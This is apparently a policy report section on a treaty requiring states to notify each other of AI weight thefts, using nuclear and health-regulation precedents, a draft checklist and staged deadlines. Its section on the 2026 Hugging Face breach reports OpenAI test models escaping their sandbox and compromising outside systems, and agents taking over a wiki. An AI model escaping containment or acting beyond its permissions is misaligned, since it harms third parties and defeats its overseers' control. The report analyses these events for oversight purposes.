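A model stolen before anyone has tested it, perhaps halfway through training, is a hard case because the notifying state could truthfully say that it knew of no dangerous capability. The treaty could presume that an untested model is as capable as the developer's best tested one until tests show otherwise. That would produce some unnecessary notices about half-trained models, but an unnecessary notice is easier to correct than a missing one. A fixed threshold score would also soon be out of date, because a score that is alarming this year may be ordinary among freely available models next year.

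**The gap to the best open-weight model.** Comparing the leaked model with the best open-weight model avoids that problem, because the standard rises as open-weight models improve. The gap also measures what the thief has gained.

Mythos 5 is a hard case. If the open-weight GLM 5.3 matches it, as one blogger claims, the United States might not have to report a theft. But two models can be equal on average and differ in the skill that matters. Suppose the stolen model solves 70 of the 100 tasks in a hacking test and the best open-weight model solves 68. If the stolen model solves eight of the ten hardest tasks and the open-weight model solves only one, the thief has gained an ability that the best open-weight model lacks. The comparison should therefore cover each kind of misuse separately, give most weight to the hardest tasks, and test both models without safeguards.

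If the treaty compares the stolen model with the open-weight models available just before the breach, a government could not escape the duty to report by waiting until open-weight models caught up. Nor could it argue after a public leak that there was no gap because the leaked model was now freely available. A theft that came to light a year later would still be reportable, and the notice could help investigators re-examine attacks from the intervening months.

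Comparing a stolen model's ability with that of open-weight models misses the danger to businesses that use the stolen model, because an equally capable open-weight model would not help a thief find the stolen model's weaknesses. A small gap in ability should therefore not be enough by itself to excuse a state from telling others.

The usual safeguards do not last long after a theft, so for most stolen models it is a poor argument that the model is harmless because it refuses dangerous requests. For example, a state that judged a theft of Fable 5 by how the public version behaves would overlook that the thief also has Mythos 5.

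A model whose developer left dangerous biology out of the training data is harder to judge. It has no refusal to remove, and tests would show little ability to help with a weapon. But a thief with expertise and enough chips could train it further on the missing material, though this might take much more work than removing a refusal. The best approach is probably to test the model after a set amount of further training, specified in the technical annex. Experts would then account for removable safeguards when measuring capability, instead of treating them as a separate condition.

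A second trigger for the duty to notify could follow the Austrian, Italian and Swiss idea from 1986. A government that takes protective measures at home because of a breach, such as warning its hospitals and power companies or ordering its agencies to speed up security updates, evidently considers the breach serious and should have to warn other states. Outsiders can sometimes check whether a government has taken such measures, since a warning to hundreds of companies is hard to keep secret.

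A rule that requires notice only when a state has taken protective measures would be hard to apply to a government that quietly strengthens only its military networks, or that takes no measures at home in order to avoid the duty. A workable rule would therefore require notice if the stolen model is clearly more capable than the best open-weight model at any listed kind of misuse, or if the state has taken special measures to protect itself. The notifying state would still make the first judgment, but it would have to use a published method, and other governments could later ask to see the results.

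### A voluntary track for military and intelligence models

Article 3 says that states "may notify" others of nuclear accidents that Article 1 does not cover. It came out of a dispute over nuclear weapons. Argentina, France, Greece, India, Iran, Japan and Spain wanted a duty to report any nuclear accident with significant effects abroad. The United States opposed any mention of weapons, even an implicit one, until the day before the talks ended. Its expert argued that weapons accidents were too small a hazard to need detailed obligations, and cited national security. The Indian expert replied that if such accidents were so unlikely, the nuclear powers would have almost nothing to report and no reason to object.

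In return for the voluntary wording, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and China said they would report, or were prepared to report, accidents with weapons. France had favoured the wider duty, but said that states implicitly kept the right to withhold information that might endanger their security. Moser calls the gap regrettable and attributes it to the nuclear powers' refusal to accept international rules for their weapons.

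The duty exempts only accidents with nuclear weapons and weapon tests, according to the IAEA Bulletin (1998), and Article 1 covers military reactors like any others. This is a precedent for the narrow exclusion suggested earlier, which would exempt models that exist only in military versions but not whole data centres.

The drawback is that reporting would be voluntary for models built for offensive hacking, which may be the most dangerous ones a thief could take. Voluntary reporting is also likely to work less well for weights than for nuclear weapons. If an accident with a warhead spreads radiation abroad, foreign monitors may detect it, so a government that breaks its promise to report risks being found out. A government that conceals the theft of an intelligence model faces no comparable risk until someone uses the model and investigators recognise it.

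A rule like Article 3 would therefore give other states little protection, but the United States and China may not accept a binding duty for commercial models without it. If so, each government should declare publicly, before the treaty takes effect, that it will at least warn others when a stolen military model could endanger civilian hospitals, power grids or water supplies. The warning need not identify the model or reveal what the agency used it for.

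## Which breaches to report, using a checklist like that of the health regulations

When a developer reports a possible theft, a government official has to decide whether other states must be told. A general test, such as whether the model is clearly more capable than the best open-weight model, requires a lot of judgment under pressure. A checklist makes the decision quicker and lets other governments see later how the official answered each question.

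Governments already use a checklist to decide which disease outbreaks to report. Under the International Health Regulations (IHR), which bind almost every country, a state must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of all events that "may constitute a public health emergency of international concern".

### How the health checklist works

The checklist, which WHO calls a decision instrument, is in Annex 2 of the *International Health Regulations (2005)*. A state must always report a case of smallpox, SARS, polio caused by a wild virus, or human influenza of a new subtype. Officials don't have to assess how serious the case is.

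Another list contains diseases that officials must always assess but may not have to report. It includes cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, West Nile fever, haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola, and diseases of regional concern such as dengue. Officials assess them, and any other event of potential international concern, by answering four questions:

| Question | Examples of grounds for a yes |
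|---|---|
| Is the public health impact serious? | Deaths are high for the place and time, or the country needs outside help |
| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | The cause is unknown, or the country had already eliminated the disease |
| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | There are linked cases abroad, or a patient has recently travelled |
| Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Similar events led to restrictions, or foreign officials are asking for information |

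If at least two answers are yes, the state must notify WHO. Otherwise it does not report yet, but officials must reassess the event when they learn more. Suppose a few people catch cholera in a border town where the disease is common. The risk of spread is significant, but the other three answers are no, so the state does not have to report. If the outbreak grows until the local hospitals need foreign help, the impact becomes serious and the state must report.

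The checklist also covers events of unknown cause. An amendment WHO circulated in 2024 specifically mentions clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown or new cause, though it does not bind states that rejected it.

Two features of the health regulations would suit model weights well. First, officials can call an event serious because of what it could do, "even if no or very few human cases have yet been identified". Second, a government can report an event without conceding that it is an emergency, because WHO's Director-General decides that after hearing from a committee of experts.

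### Whether officials reach the same answer

A checklist is of little use if officials in different countries draw different conclusions from the same facts. *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?* (Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues, 2011) tested whether they do, using ten invented events. WHO paid for the study and employed two of the five researchers. The study invited the offices that send reports to WHO, called national focal points, in 193 countries, and 142 took part between November 2009 and January 2010.

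Each office judged whether an event met each of the four criteria and whether the state should report it. Seven public health experts judged the same events, and the researchers treated an answer as correct if at least five experts gave it.

For six of the events, between 76% and 91% of the offices agreed that the state should report. On the other four they split almost evenly, with 54% to 60% choosing the more common answer. A median of 82% of offices agreed with the experts on the five events that the experts would report, but only 51% on the four that the experts would not. The experts could not settle the remaining case, an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in animals, which 78% of the offices would have reported.

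The offices had little trouble with obvious cases. They agreed that heavy arsenic contamination of drinking water was serious, and that injuries from an accidental explosion would not spread abroad. They disagreed about matters of degree, such as whether a moderate rise in dengue was serious. They also disagreed about whether a bacterium that resisted all antibiotics was unexpected, given that resistance was growing generally. Five of the ten closest splits on individual criteria were about international spread, partly because the annex does not define a "significant" risk.

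About 64% of the offices also did not follow the rule that two yes answers require a report at least once, which affected 15% of all assessments. Even for a case of wild polio, which a state must always report, at least 9% of the offices did not call for a report.

In *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (2012), Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues tested whether the checklist gives the right answer. An investigator applied it to 175 real events, such as the appearance of a new or drug-resistant infection, using only the information available at the time. Three experts who did not know the investigator's answers then judged in hindsight which events had been of international concern.

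The investigator would have reported 44 of the 46 events that mattered, but also 80 of the 129 that did not, so only about 35% of the 124 reports would have been about events that mattered. The investigator's answers matched the experts' later judgment only half the time on seriousness and 81% of the time on international spread.

The result on spread seems to contradict the survey, in which officials disagreed most on the question about spread. But a single investigator applied the checklist to the real events, so that study cannot show whether several officials would have agreed. Both teams recommend more specific criteria.

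Many officials want this too. In *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations*, Anema, Druyts and colleagues (2012) surveyed 133 national offices. Half wanted numerical thresholds for particular diseases, and 68% wanted more practice cases. The paper also mistakenly includes cholera, plague and yellow fever among the diseases that states must always report. A checklist for weights should have only one list, since even researchers who evaluate the annex can confuse its two.

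Neither experiment shows what governments do when a report would embarrass them. Haustein and colleagues cite a WHO audit which found that the national offices were not yet a major source of early information about events. They suspect poor communication or politics within countries, since the offices recognised most of the reportable events in the survey.

### The closest counterpart for AI

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose a checklist for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. Officials work through eight criteria in order:

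1. Was AI a causal factor?
2. Is the system in scope, or does an exclusion apply, for example for military use?
3. Does the incident require immediate escalation? It does if a model gave expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if someone took the weights of a dangerous model, or if the developer cannot confirm that it can still control a system.
4. Is the incident part of a pattern? If so, officials assess the combined harm.
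5. Has there been harm of a recognised kind, and does it reach at least the fourth of five levels of severity?
6. Do states need to coordinate to stop the harm spreading or to respond to it?
7. Does irreversible harm in one country have consequences for others?
8. Has a near miss revealed a weakness that other developers or countries may share?

There are three possible outcomes. "Escalate" means states need to coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means no international response is necessary.

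A weight theft leads straight to escalation, even if nobody has been harmed yet. This rule is modeled on the diseases that states must always report. Gomez and Machado (2026), in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, explain that there is little time to intervene and that no single party can see the whole path from theft to harm.

Immediate escalation applies only if nobody has confirmed that the weights are contained. A treaty on weights should leave out this condition, because nobody can be sure they have found every copy. If the condition stayed, a government could seize one of the thief's servers, declare the breach contained and not tell other states.

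The researchers applied their criteria to ten incidents:

| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Claude Code for espionage | Escalate |
| Grok generated sexualised deepfakes of people without their consent | Escalate |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, exposed its database | Alert |
| Chatbot users showed signs of psychological harm | Escalate |
| An AI agent defamed a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert |
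| Indian police disrupted an alleged plot to use ricin | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to select targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to report violent chats before a school shooting in Canada | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funded an influence campaign | Escalate |
| A pro-Kremlin network planted false articles for AI models to train on | Escalate |

The criteria worked best for a single, severe event with a clear cause, such as the espionage campaign, and a weight theft is usually such an event. But none of the ten incidents was a weight theft, so the test does not show whether officials could judge on the first day how dangerous a stolen model is. Nor does it show whether officials in different countries would have reached the same results, because the researchers applied their own criteria.

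Trying the checklist on a theft would probably have exposed a problem with the order of the questions. If a human hacker steals a model, AI did not cause the incident, so an official who read the first question literally would discard the incident. A theft from a military network could fail at the next question, as the military targeting case did. In both cases the official would never reach the criterion about weights. A checklist for breaches should therefore begin with a question about the stolen model.

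### Laws that wait for harm

Gomez and colleagues also compared their criteria with California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act as of April 2026. They found that, in most cases, both laws require a company to report an incident only after harm has occurred.

By their account, SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- access to, changes to or theft of a model's weights that results in death or injury
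- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to escape its developer's controls, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

Only the item on deception applies before anyone is harmed. The item on weight theft requires harm, and only some passages count property damage as harm. Either way, a developer would not have to report a newly discovered theft with no known consequences under the weight-theft item.

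The EU AI Act defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. A rights infringement can qualify without any of the other harms, but a theft of weights would not normally count as a rights infringement.

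The Act's voluntary companion, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, comes closer to covering thefts. Companies that sign it should report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the copying of weights. But according to Gomez and colleagues, the fast deadline for these reports applies when a company has reason to think its model helped cause the breach. That condition fits a model copying itself to an outside server better than a theft by a human.

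These rules cover what companies tell the authorities, not what states would tell each other under a treaty. But a government cannot warn other states of a theft it has not heard about, so each party to a treaty on weights would have to make its developers report thefts before any harm is known.

### A draft checklist for weight breaches

States can report smallpox without a debate because a laboratory can identify it. Deciding whether to report a weight theft could be almost as simple if governments assessed the models in advance. They would keep a list of restricted models that, without safeguards, clearly outperform the best open-weight model at any kind of misuse named in the treaty. They might update it every three months. After a theft, an official would only have to check whether the model was on the list.

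The EU's Seveso III rules on industrial accidents, which Gomez and colleagues describe, are a precedent. They apply to a plant according to the quantity of dangerous substances it handles, so its operator knows its duties before any accident. An untested model would count as listed if its developer's best tested model is listed.

Officials would use the checklist once they had reasonable grounds to believe that someone had copied restricted weights. The state would always have to send a notice if any of these statements was true:

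- The model was on the list when the copying probably took place.
- The state has taken special measures to protect itself because of the breach.
- Someone has used the copy in an attack.

Harm would thus be enough to require a notice, but a state would not have to wait for it.

For all other breaches, officials would answer three questions and send a notice if at least two of the answers were yes:

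1. Do hospitals, banks, utilities or government bodies in another state rely on the model?
2. Could the thief's method work against another developer or data centre?
3. Do investigators need another state to act, for example by preserving server logs?

Asking about users helps protect people who rely on the model, because the thief can now study its weaknesses. Asking about the method helps protect the laboratories that the thief may try next. The question about foreign help has a precedent in Annex 2, which treats a need for outside assistance as a reason to call an outbreak serious.

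This draft omits two of the questions in the health regulations. Almost any theft of a model's weights would be unusual today, so asking whether it was unusual would not separate important thefts from minor ones. The question about travel and trade restrictions requires officials to predict how other governments will react, and Haustein and colleagues warn that politics may heavily influence the answer.

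The treaty would have to define the remaining terms, because the health officials disagreed where terms were undefined. A hospital could count as relying on a model if it could not safely provide a service for a day without the model. A method could count as usable elsewhere unless the weakness it exploits exists only in the developer's own systems or everyone affected has fixed it. Governments may prefer other definitions, but they should agree on them before the first theft.

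### Three invented breaches

Suppose an intruder copies a half-trained model from a developer's data centre. Nobody has tested the model, but it is on the list because the developer's best finished model is. The state must therefore send a notice, and officials can skip the three questions.

In another case, an employee of a cloud company exploits a flaw in software that other cloud companies use to copy an old customer-service model. The model is less capable than several open-weight models, and banks in four other countries rely on it. Police have seized the only server that held the copy and need no foreign help.

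Finally, a university researcher posts the weights of a translation model online. The researcher had lawful access to the files, so there is no method of attack that others could reuse. No essential service abroad seems to rely on the model, but the files are on a server in a neighbouring country, and police need that country's help to find out who downloaded them. Two weeks later, a foreign hospital reports that it relies on the model to translate instructions for patients.

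| | Half-trained model | Customer-service model | Translation model |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the list? | Yes | No | No |
| Special protective measures? | Not needed | No | No |
| Copy used in an attack? | Not needed | No | No |
| Essential users abroad? | Not needed | Yes | No, then yes |
| Method usable elsewhere? | Not needed | Yes | No |
| Foreign help needed? | Not needed | No | Yes |
| Result | Notice | Notice | No notice, then notice |

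A test based only on capability would have missed the customer-service model. But if every cloud company had already fixed the flaw, only one answer would be yes, and the state would not have to report the breach, even though banks in four countries were at risk. Those countries' governments might reasonably object, though the developer could still warn the banks directly.

The notice about the translation model is probably of little use to most states. The neighbouring country learned of the leak when police asked for its help, and the hospital had also heard of it. Requiring all three answers to be yes would avoid this notice, but it would also leave the customer-service model unreported.

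Three cases cannot show whether officials would apply the checklist consistently. Before a treaty takes effect, governments could repeat Haustein and colleagues' experiment by sending every national office the same invented breaches. Most should be borderline, because the health officials already agreed on the obvious cases. Gomez and Machado recommend walking through each kind of incident to find out who can see what, and when. That would show whether officials could answer the checklist's questions in time. For example, it would show whether a developer knows which foreign hospitals use its model.

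### False alarms and missed thefts

Suppose officials around the world assess 20 suspected breaches a year, and four of them really matter to other states. If the weights checklist performed as the health checklist did in the study of real outbreaks, states would normally report all four, along with about ten of the other 16. A stricter checklist might cut the false alarms to two but miss one of the serious breaches:

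| | Looser checklist | Stricter checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Serious breaches reported | 4 | 3 |
| Serious breaches missed | 0 | 1 |
| False alarms | 10 | 2 |

The looser checklist prevents one miss a year but causes eight more false alarms, so it is the better choice if a miss does more than eight times as much damage as a false alarm. If each false alarm took each of 50 governments two working days to handle, eight would take 800 working days, or between three and four years of one person's work. A stolen model that helped someone shut down hospitals could easily do more damage than that.

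This calculation leaves out some harms of false alarms. Customers may leave a developer after a notice about a theft that never happened. Governments may also stop taking notices seriously if 10 out of 14 are false alarms, and then they could ignore one that matters.

The number of breaches also matters. With 200 suspected breaches a year and the same proportions, there would be about 100 false alarms, or two a week. Edelstein and colleagues consider the health checklist adequate only while states send few reports. States did send few in the checklist's early years. From 2007 to December 2011, WHO posted on its secure website only 24 events reported by the United States, according to *Assessment of Public Health Events through International Health Regulations, United States, 2007–2011*.

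Thefts of listed models should also be rare, because few developers have such models. Even if states reported doubtful cases, there would be few reports. Suspected thefts of lesser models could be much more common, so the draft requires two yes answers for them.

### When copying is suspected but unproved

Health authorities start to act before they have proof. According to *Capacity of Public Health Surveillance to Comply with Revised International Health Regulations*, more than 90% of the US states and other jurisdictions in a 2009 survey required reports of suspected and probable cases of the four diseases that countries must always notify. Those requirements covered reports within the United States, whereas for reports to WHO, Annex 2 relies on WHO's definition of a case.

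A treaty on weights could make the same distinction. Developers would tell their own government whenever they suspected that someone had copied a listed model. The government would tell other states once it had reasonable grounds to believe the suspicion was correct.

Reasonable grounds could require evidence that an intruder was able to read the weight files, along with either enough unexplained outgoing traffic to contain a copy or gaps in the logs that make it impossible to tell. A thief could shrink a two-terabyte model to about 500 gigabytes by rounding each weight from 16 bits to four, usually with a modest loss of quality. For that model, 600 gigabytes of unexplained traffic would be enough for a notice, but 50 gigabytes would not.

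Gaps in the logs must count toward the decision to report, because otherwise a developer with poor records would never have anything to report, and an intruder could remove the government's duty to report by deleting the logs. If an intruder could read a listed model's files for nine days and the logs for three of those days are missing, the state should send a notice and mark the theft as suspected. It should not send a notice if the intruder reached only the developer's office email.

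This rule will produce some notices about thefts that never happened. Gomez and colleagues favour a similar approach to irreversible harm, in which officials start from the worst case that the early evidence allows and revise their assessment later. That makes sense for listed models, where a late warning could be harmful. For other models, the state could wait for stronger evidence, such as a record of the complete transfer or a copy appearing elsewhere. Otherwise, doubtful thefts of minor models would probably cause most of the false alarms.

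Under Annex 2, officials reassess an unreported event when they have more information, but they have no set date for doing so. That would not be enough for stolen weights, because decisive evidence may never arrive. Officials should have to review each suspected theft on a fixed date and tell the states they notified whether anything has changed. Some thefts may stay marked as suspected indefinitely, because a developer can rarely prove that an intruder who could read the files did not copy them.

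## Setting the deadlines, from the company to the foreign government

A government will usually learn of a theft from the developer, so it can't notify other states until the developer has detected the intrusion and reported it, and officials have assessed the report. A treaty that gives governments 24 hours to notify other states achieves little if national law gives the developer 15 days to report the theft.

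### How soon a company must tell its own government

The European Union, California and New York have each set time limits for frontier developers:

| Rule | Who receives the report | Limit | The clock starts when the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, for a serious cybersecurity breach | EU AI Office | 5 days | learns of its model's involvement |
| SB 53, normal case | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | discovers the incident |
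| SB 53, imminent risk of death or serious injury | Police or another suitable authority | 24 hours | discovers the risk |
| RAISE Act | New York State | 72 hours | determines that an incident occurred |

The five-day deadline comes from the voluntary code, which counts the copying of weights as a cybersecurity breach. The code also allows 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The EU AI Act sets no deadline in days. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for these models. A company that has not signed the code therefore has no fixed number of days to report. Meta declined to sign in 2025.

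California's 15-day deadline runs from the discovery of the incident, according to the text of SB 53 reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) described it as running from the incident itself, which would be much stricter, but the statute prevails. The 24-hour deadline will rarely help with a theft, because nobody can point to an imminent death on the first day. Even the 15-day deadline applies to a theft only once someone has been hurt.

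Under SB 53, California may pass a report to the federal government, but it doesn't have to, and the law sets no deadline. Only the federal government could notify other countries under a treaty.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and as enacted it was to apply from 1 January 2027. Its 72-hour reporting limit is the shortest general limit of the three, but it starts when the developer determines that an incident occurred, so a slow determination delays the deadline.

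A thief may copy the weights from a rented data centre in a country with no such rule. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the EU and countries without a frontier developer, and found that only 22% of the provisions it identified were in binding law. Duties to report incidents mostly came from older rules for other industries and fell on businesses that use AI rather than on those that build it. A treaty would therefore have to require each party to impose a reporting duty on data centres as well as on developers.

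### What OpenAI told the authorities in 2026

The best-documented use of the European rules concerns a break-in by AI models rather than a theft of their weights. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI later published a technical report with most of the dates, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* gives those for Hugging Face's disclosure:

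| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's models compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion, which it has reported to law enforcement, without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the two and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its role public |

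On 31 July, European Commission officials told Reuters and other reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them of recent incidents before disclosing them publicly (Foo, 2026). OpenAI therefore contacted the Commission no later than 21 July, two days after it detected the activity. If that contact counts as the initial report, it came well within five days of detection. But it came up to ten days after the compromise began, when the victim had known about the intrusion for at least five days.

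The fuller account took much longer. In July the officials were expecting more information from both companies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating them by mid-October. The AI Office had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient and had sent formal requests for information, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

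OpenAI did not have to report the hack to California. Mission Local reports that an official from the state's emergency office told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53. The law requires a report only if there was harm, and it excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities anyway. It has since asked California to toughen the law, according to TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

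Whether OpenAI had to report to the EU is also debatable. The duties in Article 55 begin when a developer puts a model on the market, but the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype. The Act also exempts research and testing before release, and lawyers disagree about how that exemption applies when a model under test affects real systems (MLex, 2026). Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

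The same doubt would matter a great deal after a theft, because a developer's most advanced model is often unreleased, and a spy would probably want that one most. Each party to a treaty on weights should make its developers report the theft of any listed model, including one still in training.

Two earlier incidents, both from the spring, went much less smoothly. OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki, and agents had also targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. Outside researchers revealed both incidents in September. OpenAI filed no formal report about RubyGems, according to a Commission spokesperson cited in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI says it could not confirm the researchers' claim that its agents had tried to exploit security flaws there.

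News reports disagree about whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that it had not, but TNW and The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) say that the Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, had already confirmed receiving a report. The Commission's account is more reliable, since the report was sent to it. But Regnier would not say when OpenAI sent the report, so outsiders can't tell whether the company reported without undue delay. Every report about a weight breach should state when the company first suspected the breach and when it told its government, so that other states can check whether the deadlines were met.

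### The European timetable for cyber incidents

The European Union's NIS2 directive, a 2022 law on the cybersecurity of important services, has the fullest timetable of any existing rule. It applies to organisations such as power companies, hospitals and cloud providers. Under Article 23 they must report a significant incident in stages:

1. Within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, they send an early warning. This indicates whether they suspect a malicious act and whether other countries could feel the effects.
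2. Within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, they send a fuller notification with a first assessment of the severity and any technical traces of the attacker.
3. Within a month of the fuller notification, they send a final report on the cause, the response and any effects abroad. If the incident is still going on, they send a progress report instead, and the final report follows within a month of their dealing with it.

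Reporting in stages resolves a conflict between speed and accuracy. On the first day a company may know only that someone has broken in, so a law that required a complete account would give it a good excuse to wait. An early warning requires so little information that the company no longer has that excuse. Regnier said that companies reporting AI incidents must be "quite precise and accurate" about the measures they plan, which is reasonable to require after a month but not after a day.

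Article 23 also requires the national authority to inform the other affected states and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, where appropriate and particularly when an incident concerns two or more member states. The authority passes on the type of information the company supplied and must protect the company's security, commercial interests and confidentiality. "Affected" is a better test than the nuclear theft rule's "appear to it to be concerned", because a state that was not told can point to damage on its own territory.

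But all the limits in hours apply to companies. The authority must inform other states "without undue delay", which is no firmer than the nuclear wording. A treaty on weights can borrow the stages from NIS2 but will need another source for governments' deadlines.

NIS2 itself would cover only some thefts of weights. Its listed sectors include cloud and data centre companies but not AI developers. Rules the Commission adopted in October 2024 treat an incident at a cloud or data centre company as significant if it could let someone copy the company's trade secrets. Weights would very likely qualify as trade secrets, but the wording refers to the company's own. If a cloud provider loses a customer's weights, the incident would have to count as significant on another ground.

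There is little evidence yet on how well the timetable works. Member states had until 17 October 2024 to write NIS2 into national law, and the following month the Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 for not having done so fully. In May 2025 the Commission sent 19 of them a further formal warning. Governments send ENISA incident summaries every three months, but the data is anonymised and combined, so outsiders cannot tell how often or how quickly one state warned another.

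According to the preamble of NIS2, states had implemented the reporting duties of the directive's 2016 predecessor in significantly different ways. NIS2 set fixed deadlines in hours partly in response. Companies then complained that they had to report the same incident under several European laws. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single entry point for these reports. It also proposed extending the separate deadline for personal data breaches from 72 hours to 96. Both proposals suggest that short deadlines are hard to meet when each authority requires its own form. For a weight breach, one early warning to one office should be enough.

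### Limits on governments

Under the health regulations, national officials must be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours, and the state must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. This gives a state three days in total after a report reaches the capital. A state that receives evidence of certain health risks outside its territory also has 24 hours to inform WHO. A similar rule would suit an intelligence service that learns of a theft from a foreign AI laboratory.

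Governments can miss a fixed deadline, but it makes their lateness easy to see. States have 24 hours to give WHO a first answer when it asks about a suspected outbreak. WHO asked China about a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 1 January 2020, and Chinese officials provided information on 3 January, after the deadline had passed. Lateness is harder to show when a government must report a nuclear theft "as soon as possible" or a nuclear accident "forthwith".

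The nuclear wording has some merit. A radioactive cloud can cross a border within hours, and a government with a 24-hour limit might wait until the 24th hour to report. NIS2 avoids this by combining a requirement to act promptly with a fixed limit. Companies must act "without undue delay and in any event within 24 hours". A treaty on weights should do the same, so that a government with a clear case on Monday morning cannot wait until Wednesday.

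### What starts the clock

A deadline can run from the intrusion, from the first reasonable suspicion or from confirmation. If it runs from the intrusion, a company could miss it before knowing there was anything to report. If it runs from confirmation, companies have a reason to investigate slowly, and they may never be able to confirm that weights were taken. The remaining option is reasonable suspicion, which is hard to define because security staff see suspicious activity every day.

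The Hugging Face incident shows how much the choice matters. On 27 June, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about activity in its research network, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. After another alert on 5 July, responders found that an internal system had been seriously compromised and took it offline. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' activity at that time. It concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a response sooner.

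| Event that starts a five-day limit | Report due |
|---|---|
| Alert of 27 June | 2 July |
| Findings of 5 July | 10 July |
| Detection on 19 July | 24 July |

If the deadline had run from 5 July, the report would have been due the day before the compromise of Hugging Face began. Probably no rule required OpenAI to report what it knew on 5 July, since the damage was still internal, and a regulator might not have acted on a report. But after a theft of weights, a two-week difference in reporting could determine whether other laboratories learn of the thief's method before he uses it on them.

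The incident also raises the question of whose knowledge starts a deadline. In a similar case under European data protection law, Ireland's regulator fined Twitter €450,000 in December 2020, partly for reporting a data breach late. Staff at the American parent company had recognised the problem by 3 January 2019, but the Irish subsidiary, which was responsible for reporting it, did not notify the regulator until 8 January. The regulator held that the subsidiary should have known by 3 January. A rule for weights should likewise count what a developer's security staff and contractors know, or slow internal communication will extend every deadline.

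The test for suspicion can be fairly concrete. Evidence that an intruder could read a listed model's files should start the developer's own deadline, even though it is not enough for a notice abroad. A credible tip from a cloud provider, another laboratory or an intelligence service should also start it. The RAISE bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 used similar wording, and its 72-hour deadline could start when the developer learned facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred.

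This will give governments more early warnings than there are thefts. The extra warnings do little harm, because they stay inside one country until officials have assessed them.

### The longest lawful delay

Suppose an intruder copies a listed model on 1 March. On 11 March the developer finds that the intruder could read the weight files and that more unexplained data has left the network than a copy would contain. On 25 March it finds a complete record of the transfer. Its lawyers advise that only the record counts as discovery, and the company and its government each take all the time they are allowed.

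To compare the rules, we assume that the theft is reportable under each of them and that the government has three days, as under the health regulations. For California, we also assume that the state passes the report to Washington immediately.

| Company's limit | Government's limit | Longest delay after 25 March | Notice abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: 15 days | Health regulations: 3 days | 18 days | 12 April |
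| EU code: 5 days | Health regulations: 3 days | 8 days | 2 April |
| RAISE Act: 3 days | Health regulations: 3 days | 6 days | 31 March |
| Any of these | Nuclear theft rule: "as soon as possible" | No fixed limit | No fixed date |

Even under New York's rule, the notice reaches the foreign government 30 days after the theft, and under California's it takes six weeks. Current law sets no limit on the delay, because no treaty requires a notice.

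### A staged timetable

A better timetable would start with the developer's suspicion and require little at first:

| Deadline | Sender and recipient | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours after reasonable suspicion | Developer to its government | Early warning: which model, and why the developer suspects a breach |
| 48 hours after the early warning | Government to the states most closely concerned | First notice, marked as suspected or confirmed |
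| 6 days after the early warning | Government to all parties | Short notice on what the model can do, with a fuller one for the states told first |
| 1 month after the first notice, then every 3 months | Government to every state it notified | Progress report, until the government closes the case |

The states most closely concerned are those proposed earlier for prompt notice, such as those hosting other copies of the model. The government's deadlines start from the company's early warning, so a state does not break the treaty because a company reported late. The state would still have to enforce the company's 24-hour deadline domestically.

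A 24-hour deadline for developers has some support. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that they notify a government agency immediately, and at most 24 hours after discovering an incident. He based the proposal on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. It covers only models that the public can already use, so a treaty would have to extend it to unreleased ones.

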